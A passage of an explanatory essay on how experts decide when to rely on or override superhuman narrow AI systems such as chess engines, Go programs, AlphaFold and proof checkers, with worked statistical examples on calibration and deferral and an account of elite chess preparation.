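# How experts calibrate trust in narrow AI systems that already outperform them

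## Relying on a system that is better than you

Chess players, Go players, structural biologists, mathematicians and weather forecasters now work with computer systems that outperform them at a central part of their job. A chess engine judges a position better than the world champion does. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, which no biologist can do by eye. These systems are narrow, meaning each handles only one kind of task. Researchers in psychology, engineering and computer science study how people decide when to follow such a system and when to disregard it. They usually call this subject trust in automation or appropriate reliance.

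People usually judge an adviser by comparing the advice with their own answer. This works as long as they are the better judge, but mostly stops working when the adviser is a stronger system. If a grandmaster and an engine disagree about a move, the engine is usually right, so the disagreement is better evidence of her mistake than of the engine's. But the engine is sometimes wrong, and she needs a way to identify those cases other than asking whether the move looks right to her.

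Much of the older research dealt with an easier problem. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review, describes how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. It also describes operators at some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. The ship's officers could have determined their position by other means, whereas a grandmaster who doubts a chess engine has nothing of similar quality to check it against except another engine.

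### Terms

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose by it. Reliance is behaviour, and people don't always rely on what they trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI systems, and they warn that people's stated trust does not show whether they follow the advice in the right cases. For experts at work, it is better to look at what they do than at how much they say they trust the system.

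| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Acting on a system's output | A grandmaster puts the engine's first choice into her opening preparation |
| Calibrated trust | Reliance that rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the case at hand | A biologist builds on the well-predicted part of a protein structure and leaves the doubtful part alone |
| Over-reliance | Following the system where it is wrong | A forecaster issues the model's storm track on a day when the model has it wrong |
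| Under-reliance | Overruling the system where it is right | A Go player rejects a sound move because his teachers called it bad |
| Override | An expert's decision to set the output aside and use their own judgement | A forecaster lowers the model's overnight temperature for a valley she knows |
| Superhuman on average | Better than the best people over the usual run of cases, which does not mean on every case | A Go program beats every professional and still misreads a rare formation |
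| Failure region | A recognisable kind of case on which the system does much worse than its average | Short forced checkmates that start with a move the engine has dropped from its search |

An expert's trust should reflect how reliable a system is on the case at hand, as well as on average. Suppose a forecaster knows that a model is right 95 times in 100 and gives every forecast the same high trust. Her trust fits the model's average but doesn't help her find the five forecasts that are wrong. Lee and See call the qualities her trust lacks resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates better from worse performance. Specificity is how far that trust attaches to a particular function of the system or a particular moment, rather than to the system as a whole. When a system is known to be superhuman on average, most of the interesting questions about trust concern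 these two qualities.

Experimenters can measure both over-reliance and under-reliance. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants answered a problem, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. The analysis excluded problems where the first answer matched the recommendation, because a match doesn't show whether the person weighed the advice or already held the same view. Raees and Papangelis discuss this weakness in simpler measures. For the remaining problems, over-reliance was the fraction of wrong recommendations that people switched to, and under-reliance was the fraction of right ones that they did not.

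Both fractions can be calculated only if somebody knows the right answer. Experimenters know it when they set the problems, but in working life it has to come from elsewhere, such as a structure solved in the laboratory, the weather that followed, or a longer search by a chess engine. A longer search is another run of the same kind of system, so a chess study that relies on it can't detect errors that the engines share. The experiments are also limited because few of them involve experts. Raees and Papangelis count 20 studies out of 22 that used lay people or crowd workers.

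A person can rely on a good system for bad reasons and, by luck, never come to harm. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust warranted only if a change in the system's trustworthiness would change how much the person trusts it. If a player would keep copying his engine's moves after somebody secretly replaced it with a much weaker one, his trust in the original engine was unwarranted, even though that engine served him well. Taken strictly, this test is hard to pass alone, because few players could tell from the moves that their engine had been swapped for one that was only somewhat weaker and still far better than them. Their trust can still be warranted if it is based on other people's tests, because developers who play tens of thousands of games between versions would notice the difference.

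### Four kinds of system

A chess engine takes in a position and returns a move and an evaluation, a number for who stands better and by how much. It searches through moves, replies and further replies, scores the resulting positions, and picks the line that comes out best against the opponent's best play. Stockfish, a free and widely used engine, scores positions with a neural network. On its present scale, an evaluation of 1.0 corresponds to a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. Stockfish's documentation explains that a full search would stall after perhaps eight or ten half-moves, so the program discards most branches early. At a depth of 50 half-moves, version 15.1 searched about 1.5 moves per turn out of the 20 to 40 usually available. Because it discards so many branches, it overlooks some short checkmates that an exhaustive search would find sooner.

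The gap between chess engines and people is hard to measure. TechSpot puts Stockfish's rating at about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, the Norwegian grandmaster whom many regard as the best player in history. But ratings only compare players within one pool of opponents, and engines and humans play in different pools. The Stockfish developers consider it almost impossible to rate the engine on the human scale, because a person would first have to score a handful of wins and draws against it. Handicap matches give a better sense of the gap. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the world number two, Hikaru Nakamura, lost a series of online blitz games 14–2 to a version of the engine Leela Chess Zero that started each game without a knight. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, by the chess programmer and grandmaster Kaufman, reports that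 the engine also beat him 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. These were fast games, which favour the engine, and its developers had tuned it for handicap play.

Even so, engines are far from perfect. According to its release notes, Stockfish 18 is stronger than any human, even on old hardware. Yet its successor, Stockfish 19, wins more than three times as many pairs of games against it as it loses. Stockfish 18 must therefore have misjudged a fair number of positions.

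Go programs such as KataGo take in a position and return a move, with an estimate of who will win and by how many points. A neural network proposes plausible moves and estimates the outcome, and a search then explores the promising lines further. Each position the search examines is called a visit, and more visits produce stronger play. In 2016 Lee Sedol, one of the great players of his generation, lost 4–1 to DeepMind's AlphaGo on even terms. In July 2026 the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour, as International Business Times reported in *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026). He had said beforehand that winning an even game was currently impossible. In the game he lost, his estimated chance of winning had passed 99 per cent before he made a mistake in one corner. So even a correct evaluation of a position may not predict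 how a human will play from it.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence and gives two kinds of confidence estimate. pLDDT rates confidence in the local structure around each amino acid from 0 to 100, and PAE estimates the error in the relative position of two parts of the structure. The fair comparison for these predictions is with laboratory measurements. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), written at Google DeepMind, reports that AlphaFold came close to experimental quality on most targets at the fourteenth CASP, a blind contest in which teams predict structures that experimenters have not yet published. Earlier methods had rarely reached that level. On a set of 215 recent structures, the typical distance between prediction and experiment was 1.0 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), compared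 with 0.6 between two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals. AlphaFold is therefore more accurate than a biologist working unaided, but on average modestly less accurate than the measurements that biologist could make in several months.

Automated provers take a formal statement, which is a theorem written in a language that a computer can process, and return either a proof in the same language or nothing. They work with a proof assistant such as Lean, software that checks every step of the proof down to the axioms, with a small core program making the final check. *The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) traces how quickly provers and other AI systems for mathematics improved. In 2023 no AI system could earn a point at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students; in 2024 a pair of DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry,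 came within a point of gold; in 2025 several systems claimed gold. Kontorovich, a mathematician, also tried AlphaProof on a lemma from his own project, a fact about the Riemann zeta function that a specialist would call immediate. AlphaProof returned a proof that even an expert in formal proofs could barely understand. Lean accepted it, and Kontorovich moved on to the next goal.

Many provers in 2026 are general-purpose language models, which also answer questions and write computer code, rather than narrow systems. The narrow system that mathematicians trust is the checker, which is better than people at going through thousands of tedious steps without skipping one. It doesn't find proofs by itself, and it gives the same result whether a professor or a chatbot wrote the proof.

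### Three grounds for trust

An expert in Kontorovich's position needs no opinion about how good the prover is, because someone can check that its output is correct with less effort than they would need to produce it, and without trusting its source. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) compares this to solving a maze, or to colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two neighbours match. A solution can take a very long time to find but is quick to check. The share of an expert's work that can be checked this way varies a lot. A chess player can confirm a forced checkmate by playing through the replies, but no comparable procedure confirms that a quiet position is slightly better for White.

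An expert may be unable to rely on even a very accurate system if its output is hard to check. Kontorovich imagines an AI system that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, 99 of them flawless. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the bad one, and checking a research paper may take nearly as much work as writing it. Errors also build up along a chain of reasoning. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, an argument of 1,000 steps comes out right about 0.004 per cent of the time. Accuracy of 99 per cent would be very good in daily forecasting, but mathematics is an extreme case because one false step can invalidate everything after it.

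When nobody can check a system's output in time, experts may use the system's own confidence score instead, provided it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often, or how closely, the output turns out to be correct. For example, it should rain on about seven in ten of the days with a 70 per cent forecast of rain. A calibrated score separates strong cases from weak ones before the outcome is known, which an average accuracy figure cannot do. The score still needs testing against outcomes, and one that was reliable on familiar cases may fail on unusual ones.

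The remaining ground for trust is a long record on similar cases. Most people's trust in chess engines probably rests on such a record, since few of them could explain how the program works. A record is evidence of a system's reliability only on the kind of case that produced it, and the inference weakens when the system meets different cases, which researchers call distribution shift. The system may still succeed. AlphaProof had trained only on school-olympiad problems, which never involve complex analysis, but it still proved the lemma about the zeta function. Its record gave Kontorovich little reason to expect that, but he did not need one because he could check the result with Lean.

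Lee and See divide the bases of trust differently, into performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works), and purpose (whether people are using it as its designers intended). Performance is the system's record, and purpose bears on whether today's case resembles the ones in that record. Process is harder to judge, because few users can follow the inner workings of a large neural network. *In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. On that view, process is less a separate basis for trust than a possible way to check the answer.

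Several kinds of evidence can help establish whether these grounds hold in practice, but they address different questions. Players' own accounts describe how they use engines and why, though people are poor judges of whether a habit helped them. Large collections of professional games can show that play changed once strong programs arrived, without showing what the players understood. Building an opponent to defeat a particular program can prove that there are kinds of positions where it fails, but gives little indication of how often they arise in ordinary play. Protein structures determined in the laboratory test both AlphaFold's predictions and its confidence scores. A machine-checked proof makes one formal statement nearly certain, though that statement may not be the one the mathematician had in mind. Controlled experiments can isolate what causes people to rely on a system too much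 or too little, but they usually involve novices and small stakes. Studies of forecasters who use AI models every day are more realistic but seldom have a control group.

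## When overriding a better system helps

Overriding a system helps only on cases where the expert is more likely to be right than the system, given everything she can see. The system's average accuracy doesn't show which cases those are. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved a version of this rule for programs that either decide a case or pass it to a person. To make the fewest errors, the program should pass on a case only when the person is at least as likely to be right. The same comparison applies when the expert chooses whether to override.

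The expert can see the system's answer and may also see facts that the system never received. If overriding takes time or effort, being slightly more likely to be right is not enough to justify it. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) therefore adds a margin, so that the expert takes over only when the system's expected loss exceeds hers by some threshold.

### A worked example

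Suppose a system gets 950 of 1,000 cases right and an expert working alone gets 800. The system has a failure region of 50 cases, where it gets only 20 right and the expert gets 40. On the other 950 cases, the system gets 930 right and the expert gets 760.

| Way of working | Right in the failure region (of 50) | Right elsewhere (of 950) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 40 | 760 | 800 |
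| Always follow the system | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Override in the whole region and nowhere else | 40 | 930 | 970 |
| Override in 80% of the region and, by mistake, in 5% of other cases | 36 | 921.5 | 957.5 |
| Override in 80% of the region and, by mistake, in 10% of other cases | 36 | 913 | 949 |

An expert who is far weaker than the system overall would still add 20 correct answers if she recognised the region perfectly. If she recognised 80 per cent of it and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the other cases, she would add about seven. If she wrongly flagged 10 per cent, she would do slightly worse than if she never overrode the system.

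Her break-even point depends on *h*, the share of the region that she spots, and *f*, her false-alarm rate, which is the share of other cases that she wrongly flags. Overriding in the whole region would gain 40 − 20 = 20 cases, so spotting a share *h* of it gains 20*h*. Overriding everywhere else would lose 930 − 760 = 170 cases, so her false alarms lose 170*f*. She breaks even when 20*h* = 170*f*. With *h* at 0.8, that gives *f* = 16/170, or about 9.4 per cent. Even if she spotted the whole region, she would break even at only 11.8 per cent. The limit is this low because the region is small and the false-alarm rate applies to the other 950 cases.

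These figures assume that the expert is 80 per cent accurate both inside and outside the region. But cases the system gets wrong may also be hard for people. If she got only 25 of the 50 right, her break-even false-alarm rate would fall to about 2.4 per cent.

Her accuracy may also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74 per cent in the early morning to 71.70 per cent in the late morning. If the expert in the example tired enough to drop from 80 to 70 per cent everywhere, her break-even rate would fall to about 4.5 per cent. If she kept overriding the system in the same way, she would then lose one case instead of gaining seven.

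The calculation also assumes that the cases she flags are typical of their group, which is doubtful if she flags them because she disagrees with the system. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, and that within each group her errors are independent of the system's. The two would then disagree on 230 of the 1,000 cases. Inside the region they would disagree on 28, and she would be right on 24 of those. Outside it they would disagree on 202, and she would be right on only 16. If all her false alarms came from those 202 disagreements, about 19 false alarms, or 2 per cent of the ordinary cases, would cancel everything she had gained in the region, so disagreement alone is a poor reason to override.

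### "This one is different"

Psychologists argued about a similar problem long before neural networks. In 1954 Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions about patients and prisoners with those of simple statistical formulas, and found that the formulas were seldom worse and often much better. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews the later research, including an analysis of 136 predictions. Mechanical methods were better by about five percentage points or more in 46 per cent of cases and roughly level in 48 per cent, while clinicians were substantially better in fewer than 6 per cent.

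Recht argues that this result follows almost automatically from how researchers score the comparison. They give the clinician and the statistical rule the same recorded data and compare their average scores. For people with the same records, the best single prediction depends only on how often the outcome occurs, and a statistical rule estimates that frequency. A clinician scored this way can't beat an ideal rule, but she may beat a poor one or one fitted to a population that has since changed.

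An expert can also beat the system by knowing something that isn't in its data. In Meehl's example, a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90 per cent. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, offers some evidence for this kind of advantage. It paired staff with an algorithm that used only a family's history, while the staff also knew about the current concerns. The study suggests that this division of information may have helped the two do better together. A chess player sees the same board as the engine, so she can gain only where the engine handles the position badly.

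Meehl accepted that clinicians sometimes notice broken legs. He proposed counting how often they are right when they say a case is different, and ignoring them if the formula still does better on those cases. The expert in the worked example could do this by recording the system's answer every time she overrides it. With 5 per cent false alarms, she would override 87 or 88 times and be right 70 times, where the system would have been right 62 or 63 times. With 10 per cent, she would override 135 times and be right 108 times, where the system would have been right 109 times. She would need a long log to tell these two situations apart, because chance would easily hide such small differences in a few dozen overrides.

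The studies that Recht reviews compare clinicians and formulas over all the cases, so they mostly can't be used to answer Meehl's question of when to override the formula. A clinician who does much worse than the formula overall may still be worth listening to on a few cases.

### What a confidence score can and cannot tell her

The expert could use the system's confidence score to find doubtful cases. In symbols, a score is calibrated if

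P(system is right | score = *s*) = *s*, for every value of *s*.

Exact calibration is out of reach in practice, as *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) notes, so researchers measure how far a system falls short of it. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the cases into bins by score and take the gap in each bin between the average score and the actual accuracy. They then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of cases in it. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) writes this as

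ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − confidence|,

where the sum runs over the bins, *n* is the number of cases in a bin and *N* is the total. The table below gives invented scores to the 1,000 cases of the worked example.

| Average score in bin | Cases | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Right in the failure region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 588 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 8 of 20 |
| 0.94 | 300 | 279 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 8 of 20 |
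| 0.80 | 100 | 83 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 4 of 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 0.95 | | 20 of 50 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.012, so the score is off by 1.2 percentage points on average. The largest gap in any bin, called the maximum calibration error, is 3 points. Most users would call this score well calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some families of real image classifiers are both highly accurate and well calibrated.

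But the last column shows that the score is useless in the failure region. Twenty of the region's cases received scores around 0.99, and the system got 12 of them wrong. Over the whole region, the average score is 0.93 and the accuracy is 0.40. The ECE doesn't reflect this because the region's cases share their bins with hundreds of ordinary ones on which the system is slightly more accurate than its scores imply, and the two errors nearly cancel. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) gives a more extreme case, a program that predicts a probability of one half for everybody. If half of the people have the outcome, the program is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't distinguish one person from another.

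That paper proposes a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires the score to be calibrated within each of a large collection of subgroups as well as overall. This would expose the region in the table if one of the subgroups matched it. However, somebody has to specify the subgroups in advance, and *Clustered Calibration* (2025) points out that the method may overlook other groups. It therefore gives the least protection against a failure region that nobody has thought of.

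Even if the expert has a calibrated sense of her own accuracy, going with whichever of her and the system is more confident can fail. Suppose that on 100 days a forecaster says she is 90 per cent sure it will stay dry, and 90 of those days are dry, so she is calibrated. On 90 of the 100 days a weather model agrees with her, and 88 of them are dry. On the other 10 the model gives an 80 per cent chance of rain, and it rains on 8, so the model's 80 per cent is right too. If they follow whichever is more confident, they follow her on all 10 of those days and are right only twice, because her 90 per cent is an average over all 100 days and does not hold for the days when the model disagrees with her.

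Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that the problem is general. Any fixed rule that turns two parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same one. The exception is when a party is completely certain, since 95 per cent sure is not enough. A calibrated expert is never wrong when she is completely certain, so she can safely correct obvious errors and leave everything else to the system. The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show how often mixed rules fail in practice. Peng and colleagues say the solution is to collect data on both parties' predictions together with the outcomes, which is close to what Meehl asked for.

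Users can also struggle to work out how much to trust each score. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) shows that even a rational user may be unlikely to find the best policy from calibrated scores, because that policy can require her to trust some low-scoring predictions more than some high-scoring ones. If the scores are suitably aligned with her confidence in her own judgement, there is always a best policy in which trust rises with the score. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) adds that, for yes-or-no outcomes, perfect alignment can help her learn the best policy more efficiently.

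### Checking instead of overriding

An expert who doubts an answer often has another option, which is to check it. If *p* is the chance of an error, *C* the loss it would cause and *k* the loss from checking, she should check when *pC* > *k*, or equivalently when *p* > *k*/*C*. Mozannar and Sontag describe an older rule of the same form for programs that can decline to answer. If declining carries a fixed penalty *c* and an error carries a penalty of 1, the program should answer only when it is at least 1 − *c* confident.

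Suppose a biologist would lose 26 weeks of work by building on a wrong protein structure, and could test the doubtful part in one week. She should test it whenever the chance of an error is above 1/26, or about 3.8 per cent. At a 10 per cent chance of error, she would lose 2.6 weeks on average by skipping the test. At 2 per cent she would lose about half a week, which is less time than the test takes, so she should skip it. This assumes that the test always finds the error. If it finds only half of them, the threshold doubles to 7.7 per cent.

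False alarms do less harm when the expert checks the cases she flags than when she overrides the system on them. Suppose that in the worked example she checks every flagged case, and the check always gives the right answer. If she spots 80 per cent of the region and has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, she runs 87 or 88 checks and ends with 975 right answers, more than if she had recognised the region perfectly and relied on her own judgement there. With a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, she runs 135 checks and ends with 976. The extra false alarms take up her time but don't reduce her accuracy. At the 5 per cent rate she runs about 3.5 checks for each error she removes, so checking is worthwhile if avoiding an error matters more to her than the effort of 3.5 checks.

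The rule also explains Kontorovich's different attitudes to formal proofs and AI-written papers, because *k* is almost zero when Lean checks a proof and very high when a person has to read a paper.

To apply the rule, the biologist still needs a value of *p* for each case. In the failure region of the table, a score of 0.99 suggests a 1 per cent chance of error, but the real chance is 60 per cent. If she took *p* from the score and applied her threshold, she would skip the check on the cases that need it most.

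### How much a clean record proves

Without a usable score, the expert can estimate *p* from the system's record. If a system has handled *n* cases without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A system with a higher failure rate would produce such a record less than one time in 20. When the failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

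After 30 cases without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 10 per cent, and after 1,000 it could be 0.3 per cent. To support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000, a user needs 30,000 cases without one. She also has to recognise failures, which is harder when the system is better than she is. If she would notice only half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* cases with no observed failure doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

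The rule assumes that future cases come from the same mix as earlier ones. Suppose a system fails on every case of one type, which makes up one case in 10,000, and on no others. A record of 1,000 cases would have about a 90 per cent chance of including none of that type. The bound of 0.3 per cent would still be correct, since the true failure rate is 0.01 per cent. But if conditions changed so that one case in five was of that type, the failure rate would rise to 20 per cent, and a record without such cases would contain no evidence of that risk.

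Such changes are common when the predictions are about people. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems to keep them accurate, while some medical risk scores stay the same for decades even though they stop working well within years. A careful user might count only recent cases, but this reduces *n* and weakens the bound.

An opponent who chooses the cases can do more damage than any natural change. Once he finds a region where the system fails, he can present only cases from that region, as researchers did when they attacked Go programs, and the system then fails on every one. Even a long earlier record doesn't predict performance on these cases, because they aren't drawn from the mix that produced it.

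### What the theory leaves open

The worked example assumed that the expert spots 80 per cent of the region and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else. Theory can show whether such rates are good enough, but not whether people achieve them, and some evidence from other fields is discouraging. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites work in which people often blended their own judgement with an algorithm's recommendation. They relied on the algorithm too much when their own insight was worth more, and too little when it was worth less.

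People may also pick the wrong sign that a case is different. *Man and machine: artificial intelligence and judicial decision making* (2026), a review, describes research in which judges who predicted pretrial misconduct badly were significantly more likely than those who predicted it well to jail defendants with an out-of-state address. Such an address is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. A judge who treats it as a broken leg will have a high false-alarm rate and may never find out. Experiments in teaching people where a system fails bear directly on whether an expert can recognise a failure region that she didn't discover herself.

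## How elite chess players use and question engine evaluations

Elite chess players prepare with engines for months, but the rules forbid them to consult one during a game. They therefore have to decide before the game which of the engine's evaluations to rely on, and they often learn that one was wrong only when an opponent finds the refutation. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from interviews and from the moves played.

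### What the number means

When Stockfish plays itself from a position it rates at +1.00, White wins half the games and draws nearly all the others. At 0.00, almost every game is a draw, and wins and losses are equally likely. According to Stockfish's documentation, these figures come from fast games, with a minute a side plus 0.6 seconds a move, and the published curves are for version 15.1, from December 2022. The developers expect 0.00 to come even closer to a certain draw as the engine improves.

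People lose won positions far more often. Lichess, a free chess site, converts evaluations into winning chances with a formula that it fitted to games between players rated about 2300, well below the world elite:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × *c*)) − 1),

where *c* is the evaluation in hundredths of a point. At +1.00, *c* is 100 and the formula gives about 59 per cent, compared with an expected score of 75 per cent in engine play. *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, a question on the site's forum, points out this difference and asks whether either page has kept up with new versions of Stockfish. The exact gap is therefore uncertain, but a lead of +1.00 is clearly worth less to a person than to an engine.

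An evaluation of 0.00 can also cover very different positions. One might be a dead draw, while another is a draw only if Black finds five difficult moves in a row. The engine Leela Chess Zero used to give only an expected score, counting a draw as half a win. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that its networks have predicted wins, draws and losses separately since July 2019. In an invented example, a position with a 2 per cent chance of a win, 96 per cent of a draw and 2 per cent of a loss has the same expected score as one with chances of 30, 40 and 30 per cent. A player who needs a win would choose the second. However, Leela learned its probabilities from games against itself, so they too describe engine play.

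The last game of the 2024 world championship was level and seemed to be heading for a draw. Gukesh Dommaraju, the 18-year-old challenger, kept playing, and the champion, Ding Liren, made a blunder that cost him the title. The New Indian Express reports that Gukesh's team had planned from the start to avoid quick draws in positions with some long-term promise, because they thought long games would tire Ding. The plan nearly backfired earlier in the match, when Gukesh gave Ding several chances by pressing too hard in drawn positions.

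Kelemen (2025), in *How computers changed the world of chess*, describes how Fabiano Caruana gave up a winning position against Gukesh in the last round of Norway Chess 2025 and still won. Caruana had about a minute left and couldn't find the winning continuation, while Gukesh had only seconds. Caruana pushed a pawn to f4, which the computer marked with two question marks because it threw away the win, but the surprise flustered Gukesh, and he lost. Caruana said afterwards that he had assumed the position was drawn, and that Gukesh would not have fallen for the trap if he had had 30 seconds left. He was betting that Gukesh wouldn't find the best play in time, not disputing the engine's verdict on what it was.

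### Preparing an opening

Preparation starts with a guess about what the opponent will play, and the engine is little help with that. In *Grzegorz Gajewski shares insights on Gukesh's World Championship victory* (Shah, 2024), Gukesh's head coach says the team expected Ding to play his usual Ruy Lopez. Ding chose the French Defence in the first game and kept returning to it, which made a huge part of their work useless. Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) notes that most prepared lines never appear on the board, even without such a surprise. Before the 2026 Candidates, the tournament that selects the challenger, Caruana said on a podcast that opening fashions often change because players get bored and copy one another. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that this has little to do with engine strength.

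Once the team has chosen an opening, it runs engines on the positions that may arise. Stockfish's documentation recommends using a recent version, letting it analyse for long enough, and requesting only one move, because listing several takes computing power away from finding the best. But a team preparing an opening needs to know about several moves, since the opponent may not choose the one the engine ranks first. Covering two replies at each of the opponent's next ten turns produces 2¹⁰, or 1,024, final positions, and analysing each for five minutes would take one computer about 85 hours. With three replies at each turn, it would take 205 days. Top players rent cloud computers and employ other strong players, known as seconds, but they still have to analyse some branches only briefly.

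A second engine can help players decide which positions need more time. If Stockfish and Leela give very different evaluations of a position, at least one of them is probably wrong. Similar evaluations are weaker evidence that both are right, because both engines may miss the same move. A New in Chess book on the Berlin endgame gives an example of human judgement competing with engines. In the Berlin, an opening where the queens often come off the board by move eight, the author recommends a plan that puts Black's king on f7. He predicts that after a few minutes an engine will suggest castling instead, and says he shouldn't fully trust Stockfish or Komodo, another engine, in such positions. Engines have changed since then, and Caruana said in 2026 that they evaluated certain positions a bit differently even compared with 2024. A team may therefore need to recheck its old files with new versions.

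The team then looks for moves that are sound but hard to meet. Kelemen describes players who deliberately choose the computer's third-best move 20 moves into a line, because it keeps the position playable and takes the opponent out of preparation. Suppose that the engine's first choice leads to an expected score of 0.56 and the opponent has already memorised the answer. The third choice gives 0.52 against the best reply and 0.70 against anything else. If the opponent finds the best reply with probability *q*, the third choice is better when

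0.52*q* + 0.70(1 − *q*) > 0.56,

which means when *q* is below about 78 per cent. The engine can supply reasonable values for the scores, but the player has to estimate *q* from what she knows about her opponent.

The player must then remember all this. Luke McShane, an English grandmaster, writes in *Wetware* (2022) that his brain goes to sleep while Stockfish is running, and that he doesn't remember its answers unless he has first asked himself a question. The player also needs to understand a line in case her opponent leaves it, because she then has to work out for herself why her earlier moves were good.

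A player who is still following preparation can move almost at once, while the opponent uses time and worries about what the other side knows. Gajewski recalls stories about Ian Nepomniachtchi's strong computer and 40-move preparation for his 2023 title match against Ding. Ding clearly suffered from it but won the match. Gajewski thought that Gukesh should not try to play the same way.

### Where engines go wrong

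An engine's first answer may be wrong because the engine has not searched for long enough. Older engines had a severe form of this weakness, called the horizon effect, in which their evaluations missed threats just beyond the last move they examined. Hindustan Times' *From X3D Fritz to AlphaZero, what makes chess engines tick?* reports that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, exploited it against the program X3D Fritz in 2003, and that it had stopped being a concern by 2017. That is true for most practical purposes, though Stockfish still overlooks some short checkmates. A player can usually correct such errors by making the suspicious move on the board and letting the engine search again from there.

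Engines have largely overcome their old weakness in positions that require very long plans. In 1998 Viswanathan Anand, later world champion, beat the engine Fritz 5 in a rapid game by steering it into a dry Berlin endgame, according to Hindustan Times. Kelemen reports that top grandmasters used similar methods for years and that the last human win under normal competitive conditions came in 2005. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, whose neural network was good at exploiting long-term advantages. Stockfish later adopted a neural network too.

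Fortresses are harder to rule out. A fortress is a position in which one side has extra material but can't break through. An engine may still give that side a large advantage because it counts the material and finds no line that loses it, even though it finds no way to make progress either. Vladimir Kramnik, the champion, missed a fortress in the fifth game of his 2004 title match against Peter Leko. He had a bishop against a rook, with three pawns each, and lost after moving the bishop to g3. *Leko-Kramnik, 5th worldchampion match, October 2, 2004*, an analysis of the ending, shows that he could have reached a fortress by moving it to e1. Leko considered this move after the game but wrongly thought that he would still have won. The grandmaster Jan Timman also missed the draw in his published analysis, which he corrected the following year.

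Programmers have solved chess for positions with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns, and engines can look up the results. The Kramnik ending had ten, so an engine would have had to search it. A player can test for a fortress by letting the engine play on against itself for 30 or 40 moves. If the advantage never grows and neither side captures anything or advances a pawn, the evaluation is probably too optimistic. *The Engine Is An Oracle*, an essay published on Lichess, accepts that engines still make mistakes in a few kinds of position but argues that these are getting rarer.

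### Kramnik against Leko, 2004

Three games later, Kramnik lost to a move that his preparation had missed or misjudged. Playing White, he allowed the Marshall Gambit, in which Black gives up a pawn to attack the white king. Leko's 18th move was new. According to ChessBase's *Game 8* (2004), Kramnik had clearly prepared for it, because he kept playing quickly while Leko used a lot of time.

On move 22 Leko put his bishop on d3, attacking the white queen. Kramnik could have moved the queen to d1, after which, according to The New York Sun, best play led to a draw by repetition. Instead he moved it to f2. Leko attacked it again with a rook, and Kramnik gave up the queen for the rook, as he had planned at home. In return, he got a pawn to a6, two squares from becoming a new queen. His plan relied on that pawn being enough compensation.

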